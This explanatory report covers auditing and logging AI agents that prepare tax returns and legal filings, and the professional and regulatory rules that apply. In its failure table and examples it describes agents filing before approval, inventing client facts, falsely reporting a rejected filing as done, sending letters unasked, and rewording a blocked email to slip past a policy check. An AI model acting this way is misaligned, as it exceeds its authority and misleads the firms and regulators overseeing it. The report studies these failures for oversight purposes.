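# Auditing and verifying AI agents in legal, tax and regulatory work

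## What these agents do and what an audit must establish

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task over many steps and uses other software to find information or to act. Lawyers, accountants and businesses now use agents to research law, prepare tax returns and fill in regulatory forms, and some agents also send letters or file returns. Auditing an agent means using evidence to work out afterwards what it did, whether it had permission and whether the result was right. Clients, courts and tax authorities may want to know this, as may the professional who is responsible for the work under the rules of the profession.

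A chatbot answers a question with text and leaves any action to a person. An agent makes a plan and sends requests to outside software, such as a search, a database query or a filing. Each request is a *tool call*. The agent uses the result to choose its next step. It may also change records or delegate part of the job to another agent. The sequence of steps on one task, including the inputs, tool calls and results, is the agent's *trajectory*.

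According to Thomson Reuters' *AI-native tax preparation*, a chatbot can describe the limit on the deduction for qualified business income, but it cannot apply the limit to a client's figures and file the result because it has no link to a tax engine (the software that computes a return). Some chatbots have become agents. Avi, from the tax software company Avalara, now directs a group of other agents, according to Accounting Today's *Avalara announces 'agentic AI workforce for tax and compliance'*.

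This difference makes an agent's work harder to check. A chatbot user can see the question and the answer, and can test the answer before acting on it. A partner reviewing an agent's draft return sees only the result of a long series of steps. A mistake may have occurred at any of them, and some steps, such as an email to the client, have already had effects that can't be undone.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI moved from answering questions to completing tasks in 2025. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, agents' accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. In tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, AI models scored between 60% and 90%. These figures stop in March 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so they are a poor guide to what an agent can do today.

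### Agents in use in late 2026

Ojeda (2026) writes in *When AI Starts Taking Action* that assistance, delegation and autonomous execution create different demands for accountability. Most legal and tax products that vendors now describe amount to delegation, in which the agent does the work and a person releases it.

Tax agents in the United States commonly prepare Form 1040, the individual income tax return. In Thomson Reuters' Ready to Review, one agent extracts data from the client's documents and last year's return, and a second runs the data through the tax engine and clears any warnings. It fully automates only simple returns. A person reviews the draft, and the firm handles client signatures and e-filing as usual, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI for tax preparation*. Magnetic does nearly all of the preparation, including parts that depend on context, as Gaetano (2026) reported in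 *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee*. It works inside the firm's existing tax software, and Accounting Today's product listing, *Magnetic*, mentions human review of every output. OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built Tax AI for a network of more than 30 accounting firms. Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) write in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* that it processed 7,000 individual, estate and trust returns in one season. It produces only a draft, which practitioners correct and approve.

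Avalara's agents go further and file the returns themselves. Avi splits a task into steps, hands them to specialised agents and submits the finished return to the user. Once the user approves it, Avi logs into the tax authority's portal, files the return, checks for confirmation, reconciles the accounts and stores a record of its actions, according to Avalara (2025). Other agents in the group file business registrations and property tax returns. Another company's agent can also pass work to Avi, so a single filing may involve agents run by different firms. Intuit, which makes the bookkeeping software QuickBooks, has agents that contact people themselves. Intuit says one collects working hours directly from employees and then texts the employer a draft payroll, and another sends invoices and payment reminders.

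Legal agents mostly produce documents for a lawyer. Harvey, whose customers include large law firms, offers agents that work in parallel, run on a schedule and draw on a firm's document systems, and it reports more than 700,000 tasks a day. On long matters, the agent drafts a plan and the lawyer edits it before work begins. The agent then logs minor decisions for later review and pauses to ask about anything that would change the direction of the work (Ingraham, 2026, *Two Types of Legal Work. One Agentic Platform*). Somebody therefore has to define "minor", and the agent has to classify each decision correctly, or it may not pause when it should.

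Garfield.Law, an English firm that recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000, uses its AI system to carry out steps in litigation. In a £7,000 claim that its client won in June 2026, the system generated the letter before claim, prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and assembled the trial bundle, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. A barrister argued the case at trial. Clients have started more than 600 claims on the platform. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorised the firm in 2025, stresses that Garfield takes a step only with the client's approval and cannot propose case law. In February 2026 the SRA authorised a second such firm, LawFairy, which analyses visa and citizenship routes. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, knew of no regulator elsewhere that had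 done the same.

On their own, these agents mostly read, calculate and draft, and they send some messages. They are usually designed to wait for a person to approve tax filings and court documents. This information comes mainly from the vendors, and it doesn't show how closely anyone checks the work before approving it.

### A tax return, step by step

Suppose an accounting firm has an agent prepare a client's Form 1040. The client has an adjusted gross income (her income after certain early deductions) of $100,000, and she already itemises her deductions on Schedule A. The agent finds payments of $12,000 to a surgical clinic among her papers. Section 213 of the US Internal Revenue Code allows a deduction for the part of unreimbursed medical expenses that exceeds 7.5% of adjusted gross income, but it excludes most cosmetic surgery. The agent cannot tell from the file what the operation was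 for or whether an insurer repaid any of the cost.

The agent emails the client. She replies that a surgeon repaired a torn ligament in her knee and that her insurer repaid $1,500. That leaves $10,500. The first $7,500 does not count, so the deduction is $3,000. The agent completes Schedule A, adds a note that cites section 213 and sends the draft to a partner in the firm. The partner approves it, the client signs the form that authorises electronic filing, and the agent transmits the return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then replies that it has accepted or rejected the return.

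Each step has its own way of going wrong.

| Step | Failure | How it could happen in this return |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the law | Wrong source | The agent relies on an old article that puts the threshold at 10%, as it once was for most taxpayers, and the deduction shrinks to $500. |
| Asking the client | Invented fact | The client never replies, and the agent records that her insurer repaid nothing. |
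| Completing the form | Wrong figure | The agent forgets the repayment and claims $4,500. Or it enters the correct $3,000 on the line for total expenses, the software subtracts the threshold again, and the deduction disappears. |
| Approval and filing | Unauthorised filing | The agent transmits before the partner has answered, or the partner approves one draft and the agent transmits a later one. |
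| Reporting back | False report of completion | The IRS rejects the return, and the agent tells the firm that the filing is done. |

Wrong sources have already reached the courts. Slaughter and May recount that in *Cork v Smith*, a 2026 case, the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court in London by relying on search results from an AI system, and then referred itself to the SRA. The error reached a judge even though the software only did research and filed nothing itself.

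Srinivasan and colleagues found that a figure in Tax AI's draft can differ from the figure in the filed return for several reasons. The agent may have misread a document, or put a value it read correctly into the wrong field. But the accountant may also have preferred another treatment, or the tax software may have carried a value forward from the year before. The engineers needed the practitioners' help to tell these cases apart. Whether a figure was corrected is therefore only weak evidence of whether the agent got it wrong.

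Delegation between agents can hide errors. In Thomson Reuters' *Ready to Review*, the gather agent passes data to the tax preparer agent. If a gathering agent had misread the clinic's bill as $21,000, the next agent would have calculated correctly from the wrong number, and someone who examined only the second agent's steps would have found nothing wrong.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

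*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by computer scientists, defines three terms that people use loosely. *Accountability* is the goal. A system is accountable if someone who examines it later can establish whether it followed the policy that applied and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system has *auditability* if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. *Auditing* is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. In the tax example, the IRS might question the $3,000 deduction two years later. Somebody at the firm could then audit the agent's work only if the firm had made the agent auditable before it opened the client's file, because nobody can recover evidence that the system never recorded.

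The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This holds for accountability as just defined, which concerns finding out what happened, but not for legal liability. Under the SRA's rules, named solicitors at Garfield.Law are responsible for everything the system produces, even if the logs have gaps. But with such gaps they would lose the means to discover what went wrong or to defend sound work.

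Nian and colleagues describe a log that looks adequate but is not. An office agent queries customer records and then sends an email, which turns out to disclose something it should not have. The log shows the query and the email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, that the agent reworded the message and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell ordinary work from a successful attempt to get round the rule. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a record must meet to support a verdict, and this log fails the one on context.

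Many firms will already have something like an audit record, because developers build one for their own use. It gives them *observability*, the ability to see what a program is doing internally, chiefly so that they can find and fix faults. Tax AI's traces, for example, follow each document from the client's upload through the extracted fields, with citations to the source, into the tax engine and on to the accountant's corrections and the filed return. Its engineers group similar corrections, set aside differences they regard as ordinary workflow noise, and give the recurring failures to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to investigate.

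An auditor would want much of the data that engineers use for debugging, and collecting it twice would be wasteful. But engineers look for patterns across thousands of returns, while an audit usually concerns one, and a detail that engineers would treat as noise may be what is in dispute. For example, if a partner overrode the agent's figure as a matter of preference, there is no bug to fix, but the IRS may still question the change. Nian and colleagues also report that observability records often omit retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents, or represent them only weakly, and that few systems protect the records against silent changes. Harvey says its product logs every step, which is a reasonable start, but how much the log helps an auditor depends on what it keeps about each step and who can edit it.

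### What a log can settle

An audit of legal or tax work has to establish what the agent did, whether it was allowed to do it, and whether the work was correct. *Auditable Agents* instead lists what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who was responsible. Responsibility also matters in legal and tax work, especially when several agents or firms contributed to the result. But the policies in the paper are rules a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior approval, so an agent can comply with all of them and still get the tax wrong.

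A complete, unaltered copy of the firm's log of the medical deduction would show the auditor that the agent read a bill for $12,000, emailed the client, received her reply, entered $3,000 and transmitted the return at ten past four. To determine whether the agent was allowed to transmit the return, the auditor also needs the firm's policy on who must approve a return and whether approval of a draft covers later changes to it. If the firm never decided this, the auditor can't answer the question from the log, however detailed it is.

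To check correctness, the auditor has to look further beyond the log. Someone must read section 213 and judge whether the operation qualifies. They may also need to check the insurer's statement, because the log records the client's reply exactly, but she may have misremembered. If the insurer actually repaid $2,500, the deduction should be $2,000, even though every entry in the log is accurate.

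An agent's work can be correct or incorrect whether or not it was authorized. An agent that transmits the right return an hour before the partner approves it has done correct work without authority. An agent that transmits a return with an incorrect $4,500 deduction after the partner approves it has authority, but the return is wrong. The second case would look better in the log because the approval comes before the transmission, but that entry establishes only that somebody approved the return. Garfield's founder told the Law Gazette in the firm's early days that he was personally checking everything the system produced, which will not be viable if the system becomes widely used. A log that records only approvals would look the same if he stopped checking the work but kept approving it.

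## What professional rules and laws require

Almost no binding rules mention AI agents. Regulators and professional bodies mostly apply duties they wrote for people, such as the duty to check a return before filing it, and they hold the professional responsible for what the agent does. These duties seldom specify what a firm must record, so the firm has to work that out from what it would need to prove if a client, court or tax authority questioned the work.

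### Tax practice

On 24 June 2026 the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), the part of the IRS that disciplines tax professionals, issued Alert 2026-19 on generative AI. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints the full text. The alert applies Circular 230, the Treasury regulations that govern lawyers, accountants and other licensed practitioners when they deal with the IRS. Because the OPR can discipline people under Circular 230, the alert is a good guide to how the office would interpret those rules in a disciplinary case. The alert is not a regulation, however, and according to Peck's *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?*, it adds no duties specific to AI.

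Section 10.22 of Circular 230 requires due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. The OPR takes this to mean that practitioners must verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces, and must thoroughly review every AI-created document before it goes to a client or the IRS. In the medical expenses example, the partner would have to compare the agent's draft with the clinic's bill and section 213. A logged approval would not prove that the partner had done so, so the firm would need a record of who checked which figure against which document.

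Read literally, the alert also covers the agent's email asking the client about her operation, since it was an AI-created document going to a client. The OPR may not have had routine questions in mind, but an agent that writes to clients by itself conflicts with the alert's wording.

The alert's other demands leave different kinds of evidence behind:

- **Competence (section 10.35).** Practitioners must understand how the AI system works and where it fails, and be able to judge whether its output is suitable for IRS matters. Training records and the results of the firm's own tests would help to show this.
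- **Supervision (section 10.36).** Those who run a firm must take reasonable steps to give it adequate procedures. The OPR expects staff training, rules for handling data, monitoring of accuracy and vetting of outside tools, and it wants the firm to document all of this.
- **Written advice (section 10.37).** Practitioners may not rely on AI output without verifying it, and where a system's logic is opaque, relying on it may be unreasonable. A firm is safer if it can show how the agent reached a figure.
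- **Confidentiality.** Client data may go only into secure AI systems that the firm has approved.

The alert's clearest call for records is in the supervision duty, but these records describe the firm's procedures, not what an agent did on a particular return. Managers face discipline only for willful, reckless or grossly incompetent failures connected with a pattern of violations, so one bad return would not normally be enough.

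The OPR never mentions AI agents in its alert, though it writes that generative AI can "make discretionary decisions, devoid of any human interaction". Its instructions are almost all about text and data. They don't cover which tools an agent may use, who may let it transmit a return or what it should log. The OPR says final decisions must rest with qualified professionals. That seems to rule out an agent that decides on its own to file, but it doesn't settle whether a partner may approve fifty returns at once.

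Some older tax rules are much more exact. When a client claims certain credits or head-of-household status, Treasury regulations under section 6695(g) require the preparer to record how and when they obtained the information they relied on, and from whom. If the information looks wrong or incomplete, the preparer must ask about it and write down the questions and answers at the time. An agent could do this automatically. The rule does not apply to medical deductions, so it does not require the firm in the example to keep its exchange with the client. The IRS's e-filing rules also require the firm to have the client's signed authorisation before it transmits a return, and software can check for this.

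In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the IRS could not use Circular 230 to regulate people who only prepare returns and don't represent clients. The IRS is now merging its Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces Circular 230, with the office that registers preparers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

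### What lawyers owe to courts

Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Model Rule 3.3, the duty of candour, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of fact or law to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. In federal civil cases, anyone who presents a filing certifies under Rule 11 that they made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law.

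ABA Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies the Model Rules to generative AI. Lawyers must check AI output, including legal analysis and citations, before submitting it to a court. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, she does not have to read every contract. She would then need the test to defend her work, so she should keep the results and record which version of the tool she tested.

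Courts have added their own rules, which differ on disclosure. According to LexBlog, since June 2026 New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI without disclosing it, but require them to verify independently that a filing contains no fabricated material. Connecticut's judges also require independent verification and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) announced a form for disclosing AI use and certifying the filing. A firm that files in several courts therefore needs to know which of its documents an agent worked on.

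In March 2026, a federal appeals court ordered lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* to pay $15,000 each over a brief that cited non-existent cases, according to Western CPE, a training company for accountants. The lawyers refused to tell the court whether they had used AI, but the court ruled without an answer because a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. By that standard, a firm would need evidence that a lawyer read each case, not just a log entry showing that the agent opened it.

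### Supervising an agent

Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people who assist them act in line with the lawyers' own duties. An AI agent is not a person, and state bars have found different ways to bring it under supervision.

In February 2026, Oregon's bar issued an opinion on client intake, the process by which a firm takes on new clients. The opinion applies the rule to the software vendor and does not treat the agent as an assistant, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). A lawyer who follows that reasoning keeps a file on the vendor, with its contract, references and security policies. California's ethics committee instead takes the view that competence requires a lawyer to supervise the "technological agents" themselves. To do that, the lawyer needs to see what the agent did, and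 a vendor file is of little use for this.

The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes an agent with the goal "engage a person to become a client". The agent might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer. The recipient could reasonably believe that they now have a lawyer, and the lawyer might then owe them duties. The bar suggests that the software should automatically notify a responsible lawyer of each such interaction, and that a lawyer should approve an agent's autonomous actions. To show that it did this, a firm would have to keep records of the conversation, the notification and the time of the lawyer's review.

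The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more detailed about agents. Lawyers must not let an AI system file documents autonomously, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf, and a lawyer must review and approve each document before it is filed. An agent may not send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The SRA stresses that clients approve each step at Garfield.Law, but their approval would not satisfy the California guidance without a lawyer's review as well.

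California's committee also expects more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous, and new assessments as vendors update their models. A firm could meet these expectations by recording the exact document a lawyer approved, what the agent had access to, and when the model changed. The guidance does not list these records, but a lawyer would probably struggle to show compliance without them.

Florida's bar is considering an advisory opinion that agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment, according to Robert's *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (2026). Under the draft, clients should also know when they are communicating with an AI program. An ethics committee is due to vote on the draft in December 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. The New York State Bar Association's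 *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, include a supervision guideline on "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". Alabama's bar issued an opinion that applies existing duties to agentic tools without creating new ones, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

These documents are advice, although the duties they interpret are binding. In 2025, California's Supreme Court asked the bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the binding rules and adding guidance on agents. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would have lawyers verify that no authority is fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind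 spot for agentic AI* points out that the draft rules never use the term "agentic AI". Their general wording probably still covers an agent's false citation, but it less clearly covers an agent that acts before anyone has seen its work.

### A test from financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts have a more precise standard for records, AS 1215. It is set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The documentation must allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand what procedures the audit team performed, when and how extensively, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both.

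Suppose an audit firm uses an agent to match 40,000 invoices to payments. A raw log of every tool call might fail the test because a newcomer couldn't understand the work from it. A one-page summary written by the agent might also fail if it left out the evidence. The firm would need an account that a colleague can follow, with links from each conclusion to the invoices that support it.

AS 1215 also prohibits deleting anything from the file after the deadline for completing it. People may still add material, but they must give the date, their name and the reason. The firm must keep the file for seven years.

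The standard does not apply to tax returns or legal work, but its test works well for both. A tax preparer who had never met the client should be able to open the file on the medical deduction and see why $12,000 became $3,000. The requirement to identify who did the work is harder to apply to an agent, because a product name is not enough if the vendor replaced the model halfway through the job.

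### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act explicitly requires logs to be kept, but only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

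These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legal and tax agents could fall only under Annex III, so none has to comply with the logging articles yet.

Most never will, because Annex III covers certain uses by courts, public authorities and lenders but not ordinary work for clients.

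| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researches law or drafts documents for a law firm | No | The Annex covers AI that assists judicial authorities, not the parties' lawyers. |
| Helps a judge research the law or apply it to the facts | Yes | The Annex lists this use. |
| Does the same for an arbitrator or mediator | Yes, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties | The Annex extends to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. |
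| Prepares or files a client's tax return | No | The Annex does not list this use. |
| Works on a tax authority's administrative proceedings | Generally no | The Act's recitals separate such proceedings from law enforcement. |
| Decides who qualifies for essential public benefits on behalf of an authority | Yes | The Annex lists this use. |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness | Yes | The Annex lists this use, with an exception for detecting fraud. |

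Even a listed use can be exempt from the classification if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, poses no significant risk and does not profile people. A court's agent that only sorts incoming documents might be exempt.

Where Article 12 does apply, it leaves the content of the logs largely open, specifying minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems. The logs are meant to serve the safety of the system as a whole, so they might not be enough to reconstruct one person's case.

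### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law can require a lender to give specific reasons for refusing a consumer's application, which a list of events cannot supply. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the lender must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

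The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. If an agent reads an applicant's bank statements, recommends a refusal and is then asked to draft the letter, it may give a reason that is specific, plausible and true of the applicant, such as a short employment history, but that had no effect on the recommendation. That letter would breach the rule, so to comply, a lender has to compare the stated reasons with whatever determined the decision.

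Lenders must also keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and any written statement of reasons. For consumer credit, they must keep these records for 25 months. The records include much of what someone would need to test the explanation later. The rule does not clearly require lenders to keep an agent's intermediate steps, although these may be the only evidence of which information the agent used.

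### Full records and confidentiality

An agent's full log of the medical deduction would include the client's income, her surgeon's bill and her account of the operation. The firm might need all of this to defend the return, but every copy adds to the risk of a leak or a demand for disclosure.

Lawyers risk losing privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client from disclosure in court. Privilege can lapse when the client or lawyer shares those communications with a third party, and a court may treat an AI vendor as one, according to the Florida Bar Business Law Section's *Before You Prompt*. Material prepared for litigation, called work product, has stronger protection. But in *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal court in Colorado made a litigant identify the AI tool used with confidential information. The court also barred putting confidential information into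 consumer platforms that lacked specific contractual safeguards.

The draft Florida opinion would have lawyers warn clients that the prompts and chat histories clients create on third-party services may not be privileged. An audit log could therefore become evidence for the other side. Firms have a reason to control where logs are stored and who can read them, and may be tempted to keep less. Recording conversations raises a similar problem. In a December 2025 opinion, the New York City Bar compared AI transcription of lawyer-client conversations with older forms of recording, which bar guidance had generally discouraged lawyers from using, according to CLM.

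Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it a crime for a tax preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose tax return information, or to use it for anything except preparing a return, unless an exception applies or the client consents. Section 6713 adds civil penalties. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, the regulations define tax return information as anything furnished for, or in connection with, preparing a return. The definition also covers what the preparer derives from that information and the IRS's notice that it has accepted or rejected an electronic return, so it would include almost every useful line in an AI tax agent's log.

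One exception allows disclosure for quality or peer review, but only lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (human practitioners licensed by the IRS) and enrolled actuaries may carry out the review. A firm that wanted an AI specialist without one of these credentials to examine its logs would need another exception or the client's consent. Vendors that want to use the logs to improve their products would also need an exception or consent, because the statute restricts use as well as disclosure.

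In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (*data minimisation*) and to keep it no longer than necessary. These rules do not prohibit detailed logs, but a firm must be able to justify what it keeps. It might log a reference to the surgeon's bill instead of another copy, provided the bill itself is kept unchanged for as long as anyone may need to check the log.

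### What the law leaves unspecified

Apart from special cases such as the rules on tax credits, none of these duties specifies which of an agent's steps a firm must record. A regulator might accept a list of filings and approvals, or might expect a record of every search, failed attempt and change of model. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, in which AI safety researchers set out shared priorities, includes a principle of auditability but has no legal force.

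The rules are also vague about what counts as adequate human review. California wants "meaningful" supervision and the OPR wants "thorough" review, but neither states how long a reviewer should spend, what they must open, or whether they may check only a sample. An ABA task force has acknowledged that agentic AI raises hard questions about supervision, as Bloomberg Government reports in *ABA Highlights AI’s Challenges for Legal Education and Liability*. Federal courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Their effort to write AI rules has stalled over the burden on litigants and the definition of AI, and officials are close to shelving it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

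The rules also don't specify who must hold the evidence when several companies' agents contribute to one filing. The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep only the logs under their control, so each might hold only part of the trajectory. A firm can address this by contract if it does so before the work begins.

Retention periods vary as well. The IRS normally has three years after a filing to assess more tax, and six if the return omits a large amount of income. A firm that kept logs for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted its log of the medical deduction well before the IRS asked about it.

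## What an action log must contain

The law rarely specifies which of an agent's steps a firm must record, so the firm has to decide based on what an auditor would need to know. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) takes this approach and treats the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is who or what was responsible, and σ is the protection of the record against later changes.

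For the return with the medical deduction, the verdict might be that the filing agent transmitted it at 4:10 (s), after the software had blocked an earlier attempt and the partner had then approved the draft (c). This complied with the firm's rule that a partner must approve every return (ν). The filing agent acted on a request from the preparing agent, which was working for the partner (r). Digital signatures on the log would reveal any later change (σ).

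### Five conditions and how to measure them

Each part of the verdict depends on a condition that the log has to meet.

*Action recoverability* means that an auditor can reconstruct every action that matters to a policy, such as a tool call, an approval or a change to a file. The log doesn't need to capture what goes on inside the model. If an entry records that the agent searched the client database but omits the query and the result, an auditor can tell that the search happened but can't reconstruct it.

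*Lifecycle coverage* means that the log also identifies the phases of the job around the action, including retries, approvals and hand-offs to other agents.

*Policy checkability* means that the log holds enough information to determine whether the agent followed each *structural policy*, the paper's term for a machine-checkable rule such as "no filing without a signed authorisation". The term excludes rules that someone has to interpret, such as "claim only expenses that qualify under section 213".

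*Responsibility attribution* means the auditor can trace an action from the software that carried it out to the person who requested it.

*Evidence integrity* means that nobody can change the log without leaving a trace. Without it, meeting the other four conditions proves little, since somebody could have edited the log to meet them.

Nian and colleagues define two measures for each condition.

| Condition | Measure | Definition |
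|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all |
| | Record fidelity | Share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that survive, averaged over the recorded actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage | Share of phases that the auditor can identify |
| | Gap burden | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
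| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate | Share of policies that the auditor can decide from the log |
| | Audit detection latency | Time from a violation until the log is sufficient to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness | Share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility |
| | Attribution chain depth | Average number of links that the auditor can recover |
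| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength | Position on a four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures |
| | Verification cost | Time needed to check the whole record |

Phase coverage and gap burden reveal different failures. Two logs could each have 90% phase coverage, but if one lacked a phase for a single step and the other lacked it for a thousand steps, only their gap burden would differ.

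An agent's work on a job counts as auditable if seven of the ten measures meet thresholds that the firm sets. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) describe how convenient the audit would be. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so a vendor's claim that its agent is "auditable" means little unless the vendor states which policies and thresholds it used.

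### Scoring a log

Suppose the agent took 20 relevant actions on the client's return and the log contains 18 of them. Each record has eight of the ten fields an auditor needs to reconstruct the action. The firm has five structural policies, and the auditor can determine whether the agent complied with four of them.

- Action coverage rate = 18 / 20 = 0.90
- Record fidelity = 8 / 10 = 0.80
- Structural policy decidability rate = 4 / 5 = 0.80

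The fidelity score leaves out the two actions missing from the log. With those included, the auditor has 144 of the 200 fields, or 72%. The scores also give all actions and all policies equal weight. The two missing actions might be routine searches, or they might be attempts to file that the software blocked. If the undecidable policy is that the agent must transmit the same draft that the partner approved, the auditor can't tell from the log whether the filing was authorised.

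Measuring coverage also requires knowing that there were 20 actions, and a log that omits two of them can't show this. A firm can measure coverage in a test, where it knows what the agent did, or compare the log with independent records, such as those of its mail server and tax software. The same problem arises with phases. If the log contains no approval, the partner may not have approved the return, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest that telling the two apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, and they regard the problem as open.

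### One missing field

An auditor who checks a structural policy against a log can reach three results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the log is insufficient to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if a field required for a verdict is absent from every record that could bear on the policy, because even pooling the fields from all those records would not supply the missing one.

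They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it matters a good deal in practice. Suppose the firm's log records who approved each return and when, but not which draft they approved. If the partner approved a draft at 3:52 and the agent transmitted a return at 4:10, the auditor can't establish that the two were the same document. The same is true of every other return the firm has filed. Logging more events in the same format would not help, and adding a field that identifies the draft would help only with future returns.

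A field missing from only some records is less serious, because another record may contain it. For example, the entry for the transmission might omit the draft number while the tax software's reply includes it. The auditor still needs the number for the right document, so they may be unable to reach a verdict even if every required field appears somewhere in the log.

The result also assumes that the auditor needs all the required fields to reach either verdict, but this is not true of every rule. Suppose a rule requires both the partner's approval and the client's signature before filing, and the log shows that the client signed an hour after the filing. The agent broke the rule whether or not the partner approved. A missing field is therefore mainly an obstacle to proving compliance. But the firm usually needs to prove compliance, so it should write its policies first and derive the log's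 fields from them.

### A sample record

There is no agreed format for such records yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is a draft that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is not an IETF standard and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it, but it is detailed enough to compare with what the tax firm would need.

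The table below shows a record the firm might keep of the agent transmitting the client's return. The last column gives the closest equivalent in the draft.

| Item | Entry | Closest field in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 147 | `record_id`, mandatory |
| Client matter | Client 3316, Form 1040 for 2025 | None |
| Time | 9 April 2026, 16:10:22 | `timestamp`, mandatory |
| Agent | Filing agent, version 4.2 | `agent_id` and `agent_version`, mandatory |
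| Language model | Name and exact release | `model_id`, optional |
| Action | Transmit return to the IRS | `action_type` and `action_detail`, mandatory |
| Content sent | Draft 7, with a link to the stored copy | Fingerprint only |
| Requested by | Preparer agent (record 139) | A separate delegation record |
| Earlier attempts | One, blocked at 15:40 for lack of approval (record 140) | A separate record of the refusal |
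| Partner's approval | Draft 7, at 15:52 (record 142) | No dedicated field |
| Client's authorisation | Signed at 16:01 (record 144) | No dedicated field |
| Result | Sent, no reply from the IRS yet | `outcome`, mandatory |
| Link to previous record | Fingerprint of record 146 | `prev_hash`, mandatory |

The draft has 12 mandatory fields. Those not in the table identify the session and the preceding record, grade how thoroughly other systems have verified the agent's identity, and state whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A record written before the action can prove that a check took place first, which a record written afterwards can't do. The draft therefore calls for high-risk systems to write both for actions with outside effects.

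The largest difference from the sample record is that the draft, to protect privacy, forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log stores a *hash* instead, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change. Anyone who has draft 7 can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log to confirm that the agent sent that document. Without draft 7, the hash reveals nothing useful about what the return contained. By the standard in *Auditable Agents*, the log would then cover the action but would not make it recoverable. The draft lets firms keep the originals in a separate system linked by record number, and a tax or law firm would have to do so for as long as it keeps the log. Hashes also don't always protect privacy. There are fewer than a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match.

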